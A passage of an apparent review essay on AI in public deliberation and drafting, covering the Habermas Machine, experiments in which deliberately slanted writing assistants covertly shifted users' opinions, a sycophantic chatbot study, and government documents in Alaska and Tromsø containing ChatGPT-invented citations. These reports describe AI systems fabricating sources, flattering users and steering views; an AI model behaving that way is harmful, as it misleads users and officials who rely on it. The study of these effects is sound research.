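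Unlike the Habermas Machine, these models did not simulate an election, and the people who contributed opinions could not criticise the result. The machine's first statements gave minorities proportionate weight even before participants critiqued them, so its design may help. Still, a short statement can accommodate one objection among five much more easily than 200 among a thousand.

### Distrust before, endorsement after

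Participants in the British experiments endorsed the machine's statements, but people in Germany were wary of using AI in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people there in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

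When AI performed the task, interest fell by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. The effects are statistically clear but modest, at roughly 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation. People were especially hesitant about AI that summarised content, structured arguments or aggregated opinions, the kind of work the Habermas Machine does. They did not prefer humans for fact-checking, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider AI less suited to it. Respondents who saw large benefits and few risks in AI penalised it little or not at all.

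Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their finding contradicts Tessler and colleagues', and suggest that this may be because their respondents only read about AI and never used it. The two studies also measured different things. The German respondents said whether they would join a process they had to imagine, while the British participants had already joined one and were judging a particular paragraph. The same person could be reluctant to let a machine summarise her neighbours' opinions and still agree with the summary it wrote.

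People who distrust AI in advance may therefore still fail to scrutinize its text later. In Skitka's flight simulations, students followed an aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. Later endorsement also does not show that people's distrust was mistaken, because they may have objected to machines having this role at all, however good the text.

The German result also bears on who is present to endorse the statements. If people who worry about AI stay away from an AI-run assembly, it will have fewer of the members most inclined to question its statements. Reported endorsement could then be higher because the sceptics were absent.

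### Critics and replies

Habermas objected that the project seemed to be using his name for promotion and argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Scholars have made more detailed objections. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal towards which organisers should steer it.

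Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In the original article, they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people might endorse it as the fair outcome of a process in which they still disagree. A statement that accurately describes a split can be useful, but endorsement is harder to interpret if a "yes" may mean either agreement with the content or only satisfaction with the procedure.

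Other critics are concerned about the role left to people. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the machine relegates humans to a secondary role in deliberation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández's *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* also discusses the machine, as part of a wider attack on treating democratic problems as technical ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, an early response on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, accepts the statistics but calls for AI to support the human relationships in deliberation. The critics have a point, because participants in the procedure never address one another. But participants do write, rank and criticise more than many people do in an ordinary public meeting.

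*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the rankings can't show whether participants engaged with opposing opinions and reasoned their way to common ground, or the model found wording that was acceptable to everyone. Rankings would look the same in both cases, so the paper calls the result "underdetermined" but doesn't claim that it is wrong.

The changes in people's positions partly answer this. Clever wording could win endorsement for a statement, but it would not obviously lead people to change their answer to a separate question about taxes or prisons. Something in the process seems to have affected what participants thought, though it need not have been an argument. Members could also learn roughly where the others stood from a statement presented as the group's common ground, and some may have moved to fit in.

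In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues present the machine as one part of a larger process in which other people or systems gather opinions and manage the discussion. They concede that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. To address this, they propose building fairness into the design and monitoring the system continuously. For example, organisers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. An earlier version could even select statements based only on the most dissenting participant's preferences.

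A fair voting rule does not help much, though, if the votes are wrong. The reward model predicts each person's vote, and the prediction may be wrong for someone who writes unclearly or in an unfamiliar dialect. That person would then depend on the later steps, when participants rank the statements themselves and write critiques.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, these objections share the view that endorsement is not enough and that participants must be able to "trace, contest, and reshape" how a system represents them. The critique round lets people contest and reshape a statement, but the published procedure does not let them trace a sentence back to the opinions behind it. Konya and colleagues' software came closer to letting its organisers do this by attaching a supporting answer to each clause.

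More evidence may come from a randomised experiment in Finland with about 400 university students in spring 2026, described in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues. The experiment separately varies whether students use AI to learn about the topic and whether AI is used to integrate their viewpoints. The planned measures include knowledge, attitude change, trust and participants' evaluations of the outcome. Measuring knowledge improves on measuring endorsement alone, but none of these measures would directly show whether students notice a mistake in an AI-written text.

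Some developers want to reduce the work that participants do. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that systems like the Habermas Machine are limited because people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save a lot of time, but it would also remove the steps at which Ben could discover that the group's statement had left out his argument.

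## Writing assistants: how much people accept and how far they are influenced

The Habermas Machine starts from opinions that people write unaided. If they used an autocomplete tool, its wording could enter the discussion before anyone saw a group statement, and participants would then compare that statement with opinions that were only partly their own. Such tools, already common in email programs and word processors, suggest the next words or sentences as a person types, and the person accepts them by pressing a key.

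The software can log every key press, so researchers know exactly how much suggested text each writer accepted, but that amount is not a reliable measure of influence. In some experiments people's opinions changed although they had accepted no suggestions, and in another people accepted many suggestions without changing their opinions.

### Co-writing about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment on how writing assistants influence people. It asked 1,506 people in the United States to answer the question "Is social media good for society?" in at least five sentences, on a page resembling the discussion site Reddit. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer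 paused, and the writer could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Independent raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences by themselves. They wrote another 25 per cent jointly with the model, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and accepted 11.5 per cent whole from the model. About one person in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of their post. These figures measure shares of the finished text, not the share of suggestions accepted. Someone who dismissed twenty suggestions and kept one long one would have a low acceptance rate but a post written mostly by the model.

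Participants were nevertheless about twice as likely as the control group to argue their assistant's side in their posts, whether the assistant was favourable to social media or critical of it. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations (the effect size *d*) towards the favourable assistant's view and by 0.19 towards the critical assistant's. These effects are small, but they followed a single task that took about six minutes.

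Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, so Jakesch and colleagues compared fast writers with slow ones. They scored opinions in the posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). On average, each assistant moved the score by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore explains only part of the effect. But participants set their own pace, so the slow writers may have been influenced less because they had more to say, not because they took longer to think.

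Few participants noticed the slant, which suggests that a committee would learn little by asking its members whether their drafting software was balanced. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30 per cent said so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced. Of those who agreed, 84 per cent called the assistant knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed said that it was not. About a third of those who agreed thought it had affected their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

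Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions after the task rather than before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistants affected even those answers, so the division into people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant is approximate. The comparison with the control group does not depend on this division.

### What writers check before they accept

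For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues gave 19 new participants a similar task and interviewed them straight afterwards to learn how people decide. The researchers played back each writing session and paused it at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking.

Most of the writers checked whether they agreed with a suggestion and kept it if they did. Some kept anything that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong!" Another shared the assistant's negative view but would probably have given a different reason for it. Good prose also made the suggestions more convincing. One writer thought the sentences sounded like the work of somebody who had researched the topic, and said "that's why I kinda started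 believing in it".

Asking "do I agree with this?" is a form of scrutiny that helps writers reject text they disagree with. Some of the 19 rejected suggestions as too negative or untrue to their own experience. But the question does not prevent writers from losing the point they would have made without a suggestion. In a deliberation, the whole group can then make an omission error, because it never hears the missing point and nobody knows to look for it.

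The writers felt in control throughout, mainly because they could always delete or edit what they had accepted. But several also told the interviewers that the suggestions had interrupted their thinking. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." That writer had tried typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics such as mental health. People were much more likely to write about a topic when they saw suggestions on it, even after the researchers allowed for suggested text that participants had accepted directly. This analysis reuses the experiment's data, so it is not a replication. Part of the link may also arise because the model continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about mental health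 would tend to receive suggestions about it.

### Influence without acceptance

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two follow-up experiments with a total of 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

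In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. A control group wrote alone. Another group received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. The remaining participants read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

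On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than the control group, as if almost half of them had moved one point toward it. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured their opinions weeks before they wrote anything, which avoids the problem Jakesch and colleagues had with remembered views. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the model was GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' opinions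 moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most people again failed to see the bias. According to Science News, roughly three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Neither Dolan nor Science News gives a separate figure for this group, so they may have shifted less than the others. They were also not a random sample, since people chose whether to accept suggestions, but this may make the result more convincing. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the people who accepted nothing were again mostly people who disagreed with it, they would have started further from the assistant's side than the average member of the control group, and a simple comparison with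 that group would understate their shift.

Someone who reads every suggestion and uses none appears to be scrutinising the text carefully, and the session log would show an acceptance rate of zero. If the suggestions still shift that person's opinion, the shift is not a commission error, because the person did not act on them and, on a question such as the death penalty, no instrument shows a right answer that the person ignored. Researchers who look only for automation bias would therefore miss this kind of influence.

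AI-written text may influence people even when they only read it and have no draft to accept or refuse. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw AI-written summaries on a page of search results reported attitudes closer to the summaries' stance than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries halfway down, so visibility may matter.

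### Why warnings did not help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants before they wrote that the tool was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, and co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The team had expected the warnings to work because most people in the first experiment had not recognised the bias and similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

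Perhaps a warning of this kind gives people too little to act on. A writer who reads it learns that the suggestions lean one way, but not which of her ideas she would have had without them. Even if she deletes the sentences she accepted, she cannot easily identify the ideas she got from a suggestion and wrote in her own words.

Warnings also failed to reliably reduce AI's influence in a different setting. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot that tended to take their side. A label stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger label, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But the label did not reliably change how right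 they thought they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it. Similarly, a note saying that AI helped write a draft resolution might make members more suspicious of the text without reducing its influence on them.

A warning can even backfire. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed research on people who know that a persuasive message is coming. Some resist it, but others move towards its position in advance, because giving way later would hurt their self-esteem more. With the writing assistants, the warnings seem to have made no difference in either direction.

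However, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, conclude from three experiments set in a medical context that warnings can reduce the biases people pick up from AI. The results may differ because medical judgements can be right or wrong, so a person who has been warned has something to check. If so, warnings should work better against factual errors in a draft than against slanted arguments. Changing how people work may succeed where warnings fail. Naaman, for instance, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

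### Accepted rewordings and unchanged opinions

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on political conversations that had nearly the opposite result. In October 2022, 1,574 people met online to discuss gun regulation in the United States. Supporters of stricter gun laws were paired with people who considered the laws about right or too strict. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3.

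When a user tried to send a message, this assistant held it back and offered three rewordings. One repeated the partner's point to show that the user had understood it, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The user could send or edit any of them, or send the original.

People accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or about two thirds. The main text of the article does not say whether this count includes rewordings that people edited first. It also reports that rewordings replaced 899 original messages, exactly half of 1,798, but does not explain the difference. The acceptance rate is therefore only a rough guide, though people clearly used the tool often.

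The users' conversation partners benefited most. Partners of those who received at least one set of suggestions rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats, which means they felt better understood and more respected. Their willingness to let political opponents express and defend their views, which the researchers call democratic reciprocity, also rose by about 2.5 points, or by roughly 6 in chats long enough for all four planned interventions. The users themselves did not report better conversations, but their democratic reciprocity rose by a similar amount. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that any of these effects had lasted.

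Participants accepted a large share of the assistant's suggestions. Opinions about gun policy moved slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. A shift as small as the one Jakesch and colleagues found could have been hard to detect, since only one person in each assisted pair used the tool and many chats ended early.

The most likely explanation is the content of the suggestions. Argyle's assistant changed the tone of a message but not its argument. For example, it might add "I can see you care a lot about this issue" before the writer's objection to background checks. The researchers compared the topics of the messages before and after rewording and found no significant difference. The assistants in the other experiments supplied reasons for one side, so anyone who read or used their suggestions was exposed to an opinion.

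But the experiments differed in other ways too. Argyle's participants saw alternatives only after they had finished composing a message, while the autocomplete tools made suggestions as people wrote. Argyle's participants also had a live opponent who argued back. And many Americans have firm views on guns, which might be harder to shift than views on social media, though this cannot be the whole explanation because Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found shifts on the death penalty. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to keep the topic and the timing of suggestions the same, and compare suggestions that change only the tone with suggestions that change only the argument.

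Distinguishing tone from argument is useful for a deliberating group but can be hard. For example, changing "the council must" to "the council may wish to" makes a clause more polite but also turns an obligation into an option.

### How a suggestion might change an opinion

One explanation is that the suggestions gave people new information. A writer may never have thought about cyberbullying until it appeared in a suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments should have shifted the posts gradually. This is weak evidence, since people may not have believed what they wrote in the first sentence.

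The comparison with the list of arguments is a better test of whether information alone was responsible. If it were, reading the arguments beforehand should have had about the same effect as receiving them as suggestions, but it did not. However, people may not have read the list closely. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed found suggestions at the cursor hard to ignore, so the assistant may have had a stronger effect partly because people took in more of what it offered.

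The researchers' conclusion from this comparison differs between versions of the paper. The preprint abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributes part of the influence to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, claims only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. The narrower claim fits the evidence better.

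Social pressure is another possible explanation. People sometimes adapt their opinions to meet others' expectations, and they might feel they owe an assistant something for its help, as they would a person. Participants attributed expertise to the software, which gives this some support. But Jakesch and colleagues presented it as a tool, not a character, and participants' comments did not seem to show that they felt obliged to go along with it. They more plausibly deferred to it as an apparent expert than agreed with it out of politeness.

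People may also come to believe what they have written. Williams-Ceci described to Dolan several ways this could happen. Someone who has written a one-sided essay may feel uncomfortable that it doesn't match their real opinion, and change the opinion. They may never have had a firm view, and infer one from their own essay. Or writing may have left one side's arguments fresh in their mind when the survey began. Williams-Ceci added that the experiments were not designed to show which mechanism was at work.

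None of these versions easily accounts for the people who accepted nothing, because their essays contained none of the model's words. The idea could still hold if the suggestions changed what these people wrote in their own words. A participant who refuses a sentence about the Eighth Amendment may still write about cruel punishment, and then be persuaded by her own paragraph. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier preprint of the same two experiments, reports that both people's survey answers and the attitudes they expressed in their essays moved towards the AI's position. Bhat and colleagues' analysis of topics also fits this explanation. It seems the most plausible account so far, but to test it, researchers would need to examine the refusers' essays separately.

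### Writers working alone

In all these experiments, people decided alone whether to accept suggestions. The essay writers had no readers who could reply. Argyle's participants talked to a partner, but the partner saw only the message that was sent and had no say in choosing it. Nobody could ask a writer where an argument had come from, or point out that every suggestion so far had favoured the same side. Other members of a real group might do this, but these experiments did not test whether they would.

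All the experiments except Argyle's also used deliberately slanted models, and Jakesch and colleagues expect most real assistants to be less one-sided than theirs. But each participant used the tool only once, while a committee member might use it every week. Participants also didn't have to live with a decision, so they may have been easier to sway than someone drafting a rule for her own workplace. The studies of slanted assistants didn't show that the shifts last, but even a brief shift may affect a deliberation, because members often write, discuss and vote on the same day.

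A group could also make the effect worse. Suppose thirty members of a citizens' panel each draft a contribution with the same assistant, which tends to suggest arguments about cost. Some accept the suggested sentences, and others reject them but still write about cost in their own words. Many of the thirty contributions then stress cost, and the organisers would reasonably take this for independent agreement. A system such as the Habermas Machine would build this emphasis into the group statement, and the members would recognise their own opinions in the statement and endorse it.

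## AI-drafted text in laws and government documents

A government draft usually passes through colleagues, managers and committees before it is adopted, and sometimes through a public consultation, so more people can catch a mistake than when someone writing alone accepts an AI suggestion. Even so, official documents containing invented research have reached the public in Alaska and Norway, and a Brazilian city council passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The US Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use an AI model routinely to draft federal rules.

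### A water-meter law in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the water department from charging residents to replace stolen meters. According to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, the model produced the bill in 15 seconds from a prompt of around 250 characters. The Independent reported that Rosário presented it unchanged to his 35 colleagues without mentioning ChatGPT. Several council committees approved it, according to NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023). All 36 councillors then voted for it in October, according to the South China Morning Post, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later Rosário revealed how he had written it.

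He told the Associated Press, in a remark carried by Fox News, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". According to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, he also chose a dull subject on purpose, expecting the bill to pass easily. *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (Singh, 2023) reports that the council's president at first called the episode a "dangerous precedent".

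None of this coverage identifies a mistake in the law. Automation bias can't explain the vote, since the councillors did not know ChatGPT had drafted the bill. They may have approved it unanimously because they read it and agreed with it, or because they trusted Rosário and the committees with a minor matter.

### Invented studies in Alaska

In October 2024, Alaska's state board of education adopted a resolution directing the education department to write a model policy on restricting mobile phones in schools. Bryan Zadalis, a department spokesperson, had drafted the resolution. Deena Bishop, the state's education commissioner, had then put the draft into a generative AI platform to look for more sources. The version the department posted before the meeting had six citations, four of them to articles that did not exist in the journals named. The journals were real, and one link led to a different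 article, called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook". These details come from *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (Juneau Empire, 2024), a reprint of an investigation by the news site Alaska Beacon.

The department's explanation changed as the Beacon's reporter asked more questions. Zadalis first called the citations "placeholders" that staff used while they reviewed the final sources, and described this as a familiar practice. If so, readers of a department draft would have to guess which references were real. Bishop later said the department had posted a first draft by mistake, and that she had noticed the error before the meeting and sent board members the correct citations.

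But her corrections were incomplete. The version she said the board had voted on still cited a non-existent 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The new link led to a real study, but it was about mental health, not achievement. The document did not disclose that Bishop had used AI, and it is unclear from the Beacon's account whether she told the board why the citations had changed.

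Bishop said the mistakes had caused no discernible harm. The board had so far only asked for a policy, and the draft it released the following January recommended restrictions without requiring them, according to Alaska Public Media's *State education board releases proposed statewide cell phone policy* (2025). Several Alaskan districts had already restricted phones and reported good results, so the case for restrictions did not depend on the invented studies. Still, a board member who wanted to know whether restrictions raise achievement would have found a confident answer that no evidence supported.

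### The school report in Tromsø

On 18 February 2025, the municipality of Tromsø in northern Norway, which was in serious financial difficulty, published a plan to close eight schools. The plan went out for public consultation with a supporting report, Tromsø kommune's *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* ("knowledge base", 2025). The report contained invented research, and the municipality later hired the consultants PwC to find out how it had got there.

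PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) found that the project group had encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier. Someone gave ChatGPT a finished text about school size to summarise, then asked it for sources. PwC lists seven sources that do not exist, including a 2018 book on recruitment in education attributed to a real publisher. As in Alaska, officials asked the model to support a text that somebody had already written, so the references could not have informed the argument even if they had been real.

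PwC's interviews show that many people could have stopped the error. Notes from the project group's 22nd meeting included a reminder to be careful with AI, but the group's list of 21 project risks did not mention AI. Somebody left a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, and nobody followed it up properly. The three people who did most of the writing were each responsible for checking their own text, and read little of one another's. They told PwC that they had started checking the reference list but had not finished. They also had two days less than they expected, because the municipality brought the deadline forward. Most of the managers received the documents on a Friday, and staff presented the plan to the heads of schools and other units the following Monday.

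*Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), an entry for a Norwegian investigative journalism award by journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø, describes the affair. One of the published articles it lists reported that somebody had warned about errors in the sources two months before the report came out. At public meetings in March, parents and school staff complained that the report had weak facts and thin analysis, which led the newspaper to look more closely at the report's wording. Then teacher education staff at the University of Tromsø, who were preparing a response to the consultation, could not find several of the works cited. They alerted the media, and the municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the plan, so the council never voted on it.

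Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director responsible for education stepped down, saying that a leader must take responsibility for errors in her area. The municipality's chief executive also left later that year. Giske and colleagues count his departure among the consequences of their work on the school report, but a separate account published by SKUP (2026), the Norwegian association for investigative journalism, links it to revelations about the municipality's spending.

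PwC concluded that AI had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This is not very convincing, since the 2021 decision did not determine which schools should close, and PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure. In September 2025, after a long dispute over access, iTromsø obtained several hundred pages of the municipality's chat logs. The logs showed that someone had asked ChatGPT which schools could close, and that the project leader had told it not to quality-check the text and sources. Giske and colleagues claim that ChatGPT generated the whole report, which goes well beyond the use PwC describes. The logs make PwC's conclusion harder to accept, but the question about closures does not prove that anyone followed ChatGPT's answer.

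### Plans at the US Department of Transportation

The American case concerns a plan rather than a known error. In December 2025, lawyers at the Department of Transportation invited colleagues to a demonstration of AI's "potential to revolutionize the way we draft rulemakings", according to ProPublica, which based its report on agency records and interviews with six staff members. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* identifies the tool as Google's Gemini. Particle.news' *Trump Administration Moves to Use Google’s Gemini to Draft Transportation Rules*, an aggregator's summary, says the goals are for Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the drafting and produce a first text in about 20 minutes. A proposal would take roughly a month to reach the White House office that reviews regulations.

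Officials in Alaska and Tromsø had to explain themselves after outsiders found mistakes, but Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, set out his priorities in advance. "We want good enough," he said in January 2026, and "We're flooding the zone," according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained and Slashdot quotes. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules cover almost every aspect of transport safety.

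"Good enough" can be a sensible standard for a routine notice, but somebody still has to read the draft closely enough to judge whether it meets that standard. Using a model to produce the draft faster does not speed up this reading.

### What went wrong in each case

The people involved in these cases made different mistakes, and automation bias can explain only some of them.

In Porto Alegre, the sponsor concealed that a model had drafted an apparently sound text. Councillors could not have discovered this by reading more carefully, so they needed him to disclose it. They might have wanted to know, perhaps because they would look for different faults in a model's draft than in a colleague's, or because they believe that people should write laws.

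In Alaska and Tromsø, reviewers of the drafts missed false content. Searching for a study's title takes a minute or two, so the invented references probably survived because hardly anyone searched, not because reviewers searched and misjudged the results. This failure to check resembles the weak form of automation bias only in people who knew or suspected that a model had supplied the references. Bishop knew, and she says she checked but missed some of the errors. In Tromsø, the person who asked ChatGPT for sources knew, and whoever wrote the comment in the working document at least suspected.

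Most of the other reviewers were relying on a colleague. Alaska's board members had received corrections from the commissioner and could reasonably assume that the remaining citations were sound. Tromsø's managers could assume that the authors had checked the sources, but PwC found that no single person had final responsibility for quality. A false reference can pass through a whole organisation this way even if nobody there trusts AI. Counting all of these people as cases of automation bias would mostly measure how much officials trust each other.

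### Why the cases don't give a rate

Newspapers rarely report that an official used ChatGPT and then checked and corrected the answer, or that a draft was sound from the start. Porto Alegre's law became news only because its sponsor announced that ChatGPT had written it, so it may not have been the first AI-drafted law.

News reports of invented sources in AI-assisted government drafts don't show how often reviewers catch them. Suppose 40 of the drafts that officials produce in a year contain an invented source. If reviewers catch 38 of these and reporters find the other two, the public hears about two failures, even though reviewers caught 95 per cent of the faulty drafts. The public would also hear about two failures if only two drafts had contained an invented source and reviewers had missed both.

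The reported cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An outsider can prove that a study does not exist by searching for it and calling the supposed author, as iTromsø's reporters did. It is much harder to show that a draft misrepresents a real study or leaves out an option the council should have considered. Omission errors may therefore be common in government drafts without ever causing a scandal.

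Public records can give a less selective picture. Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from local governments in Washington state. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* opens with a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham supported a grant application by the Lummi Nation. The project's Online Journalism Awards page lists the many uses Sanford found, including policy documents, replies to residents and responses to audit recommendations. This suggests that much government use of AI is ordinary and goes unnoticed.

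Chat logs alone do not record what officials checked. To estimate how often errors get through, researchers would have to take a random sample of the AI's answers, trace each one into the finished document and verify it there. This may become easier in Norway, where the county governor decided in iTromsø's case that the freedom of information law covers chat logs. Without access to logs, researchers have to estimate the rate from experiments in which they plant a known number of errors.

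### Scrutiny of human-written drafts

Officials in Tromsø seem to have reviewed human-written text as carelessly as AI-drafted text, so it would probably be unfair to blame AI for their carelessness. iTromsø reported 100 arithmetic errors in the school documents and several pages of old research that the report's writers had copied without acknowledgement. It is not clear who or what made the arithmetic errors, but copying pages from an old report is a common human shortcut. The review missed these faults as well as the invented sources. PwC considered the managers' review too general to catch errors in the references, and it would have been just as unlikely to catch a reference that a person had made up.

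The other cases suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Rosário expected his bill to pass because it was dull, which suggests that Porto Alegre's councillors do not usually examine such bills closely. Zadalis's comment about placeholders implies that unfinished references were common in Alaska's education department, whoever supplied them. But nobody has given one of these bodies the same draft twice, presented once as a colleague's work and once as a model's. Rosário believed that councillors would have treated an openly AI-written bill more harshly. He may have been right, but councillors who refused to vote on a bill because of its origin would not need to read it carefully either.

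The same light review may be riskier for AI drafts than for human ones. An official who cites a study has usually seen it mentioned. She may exaggerate its findings, but she is unlikely to invent the title, the authors and the journal. A language model can invent all three in the correct format. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist who examined Alaska's citations for the Beacon, said that real journals and plausible names attached to non-existent articles are typical of language models. Reviewers who never checked references may have had no problems for years, then begun approving invented citations when their colleagues started using ChatGPT.

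### What guidance asks of officials

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that officials decide what they will use a model for and keep the ability to do the work without it. Rigour means treating everything the model produces as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources. Accountability means that a named person must answer for each decision to which the model contributed. Applying the principle of rigour in full would have exposed the invented studies in the Bishop and Tromsø cases.

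Under the fairness principle, officials should ask at each stage which groups or ideas the model is likely to have under-represented, and look for the missing material elsewhere. This is one of the few pieces of advice that directly address omission errors. It is also the hardest to follow, because nothing in the draft prompts officials to think of what is missing.

Fourie and colleagues want officials to disclose more as the model's role grows. Correcting grammar requires little disclosure, while contributing to the substance of a policy requires much more. They argue that officials should disclose their use of a model because people need to understand how a policy came about to regard it as legitimate. In their view, undisclosed use is not plagiarism, because a model is not an author from whom anyone could steal. By this standard, Rosário did not plagiarize, but he should have told his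 colleagues that ChatGPT had written the whole bill.

Fourie and colleagues also disclose their use of a language model. It helped them collect and synthesise material, drafted their summary table, and assisted with criticism and final editing. They say they verified every factual claim. Readers therefore know what the model contributed, but they have to trust the authors that the claims were checked.

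The principles are recommendations, with no evidence that they change what officials do. Tromsø's experience suggests that written rules may not be enough. The municipality adopted an AI policy on 2 September 2024, more than five months before it published the school report. According to the main instructions reproduced by PwC, staff must never assume that AI text is correct and must always check it, must not base decisions that affect residents on AI alone, and may use only tools that a manager has approved. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet but gave no training in it, and the project group mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts.

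The policy's labelling rule also had a gap, because it required staff to label AI-generated text and images only if no human had reviewed them. PwC found that the school report should have been labelled but wasn't, yet an author who had skimmed a paragraph might have believed in good faith that it no longer needed a label. Fourie and colleagues' version is better here because it bases disclosure on what the model contributed, whether or not anyone has reviewed the result.

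Neither set of rules requires officials to record which sources they have read. In Tromsø, the managers had only a weekend to read the documents, and such a record would have shown them that nobody had finished checking the reference list.

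## Whether groups check AI output better than individuals

Many people could have caught the invented sources in the Tromsø school report, but each could assume that somebody else had checked them. A group may check a draft better than one person would, because each additional reader might notice a fault. But it may do no better, or even worse, because people have a reason to check less carefully when others are also reading.

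### What five readers could catch

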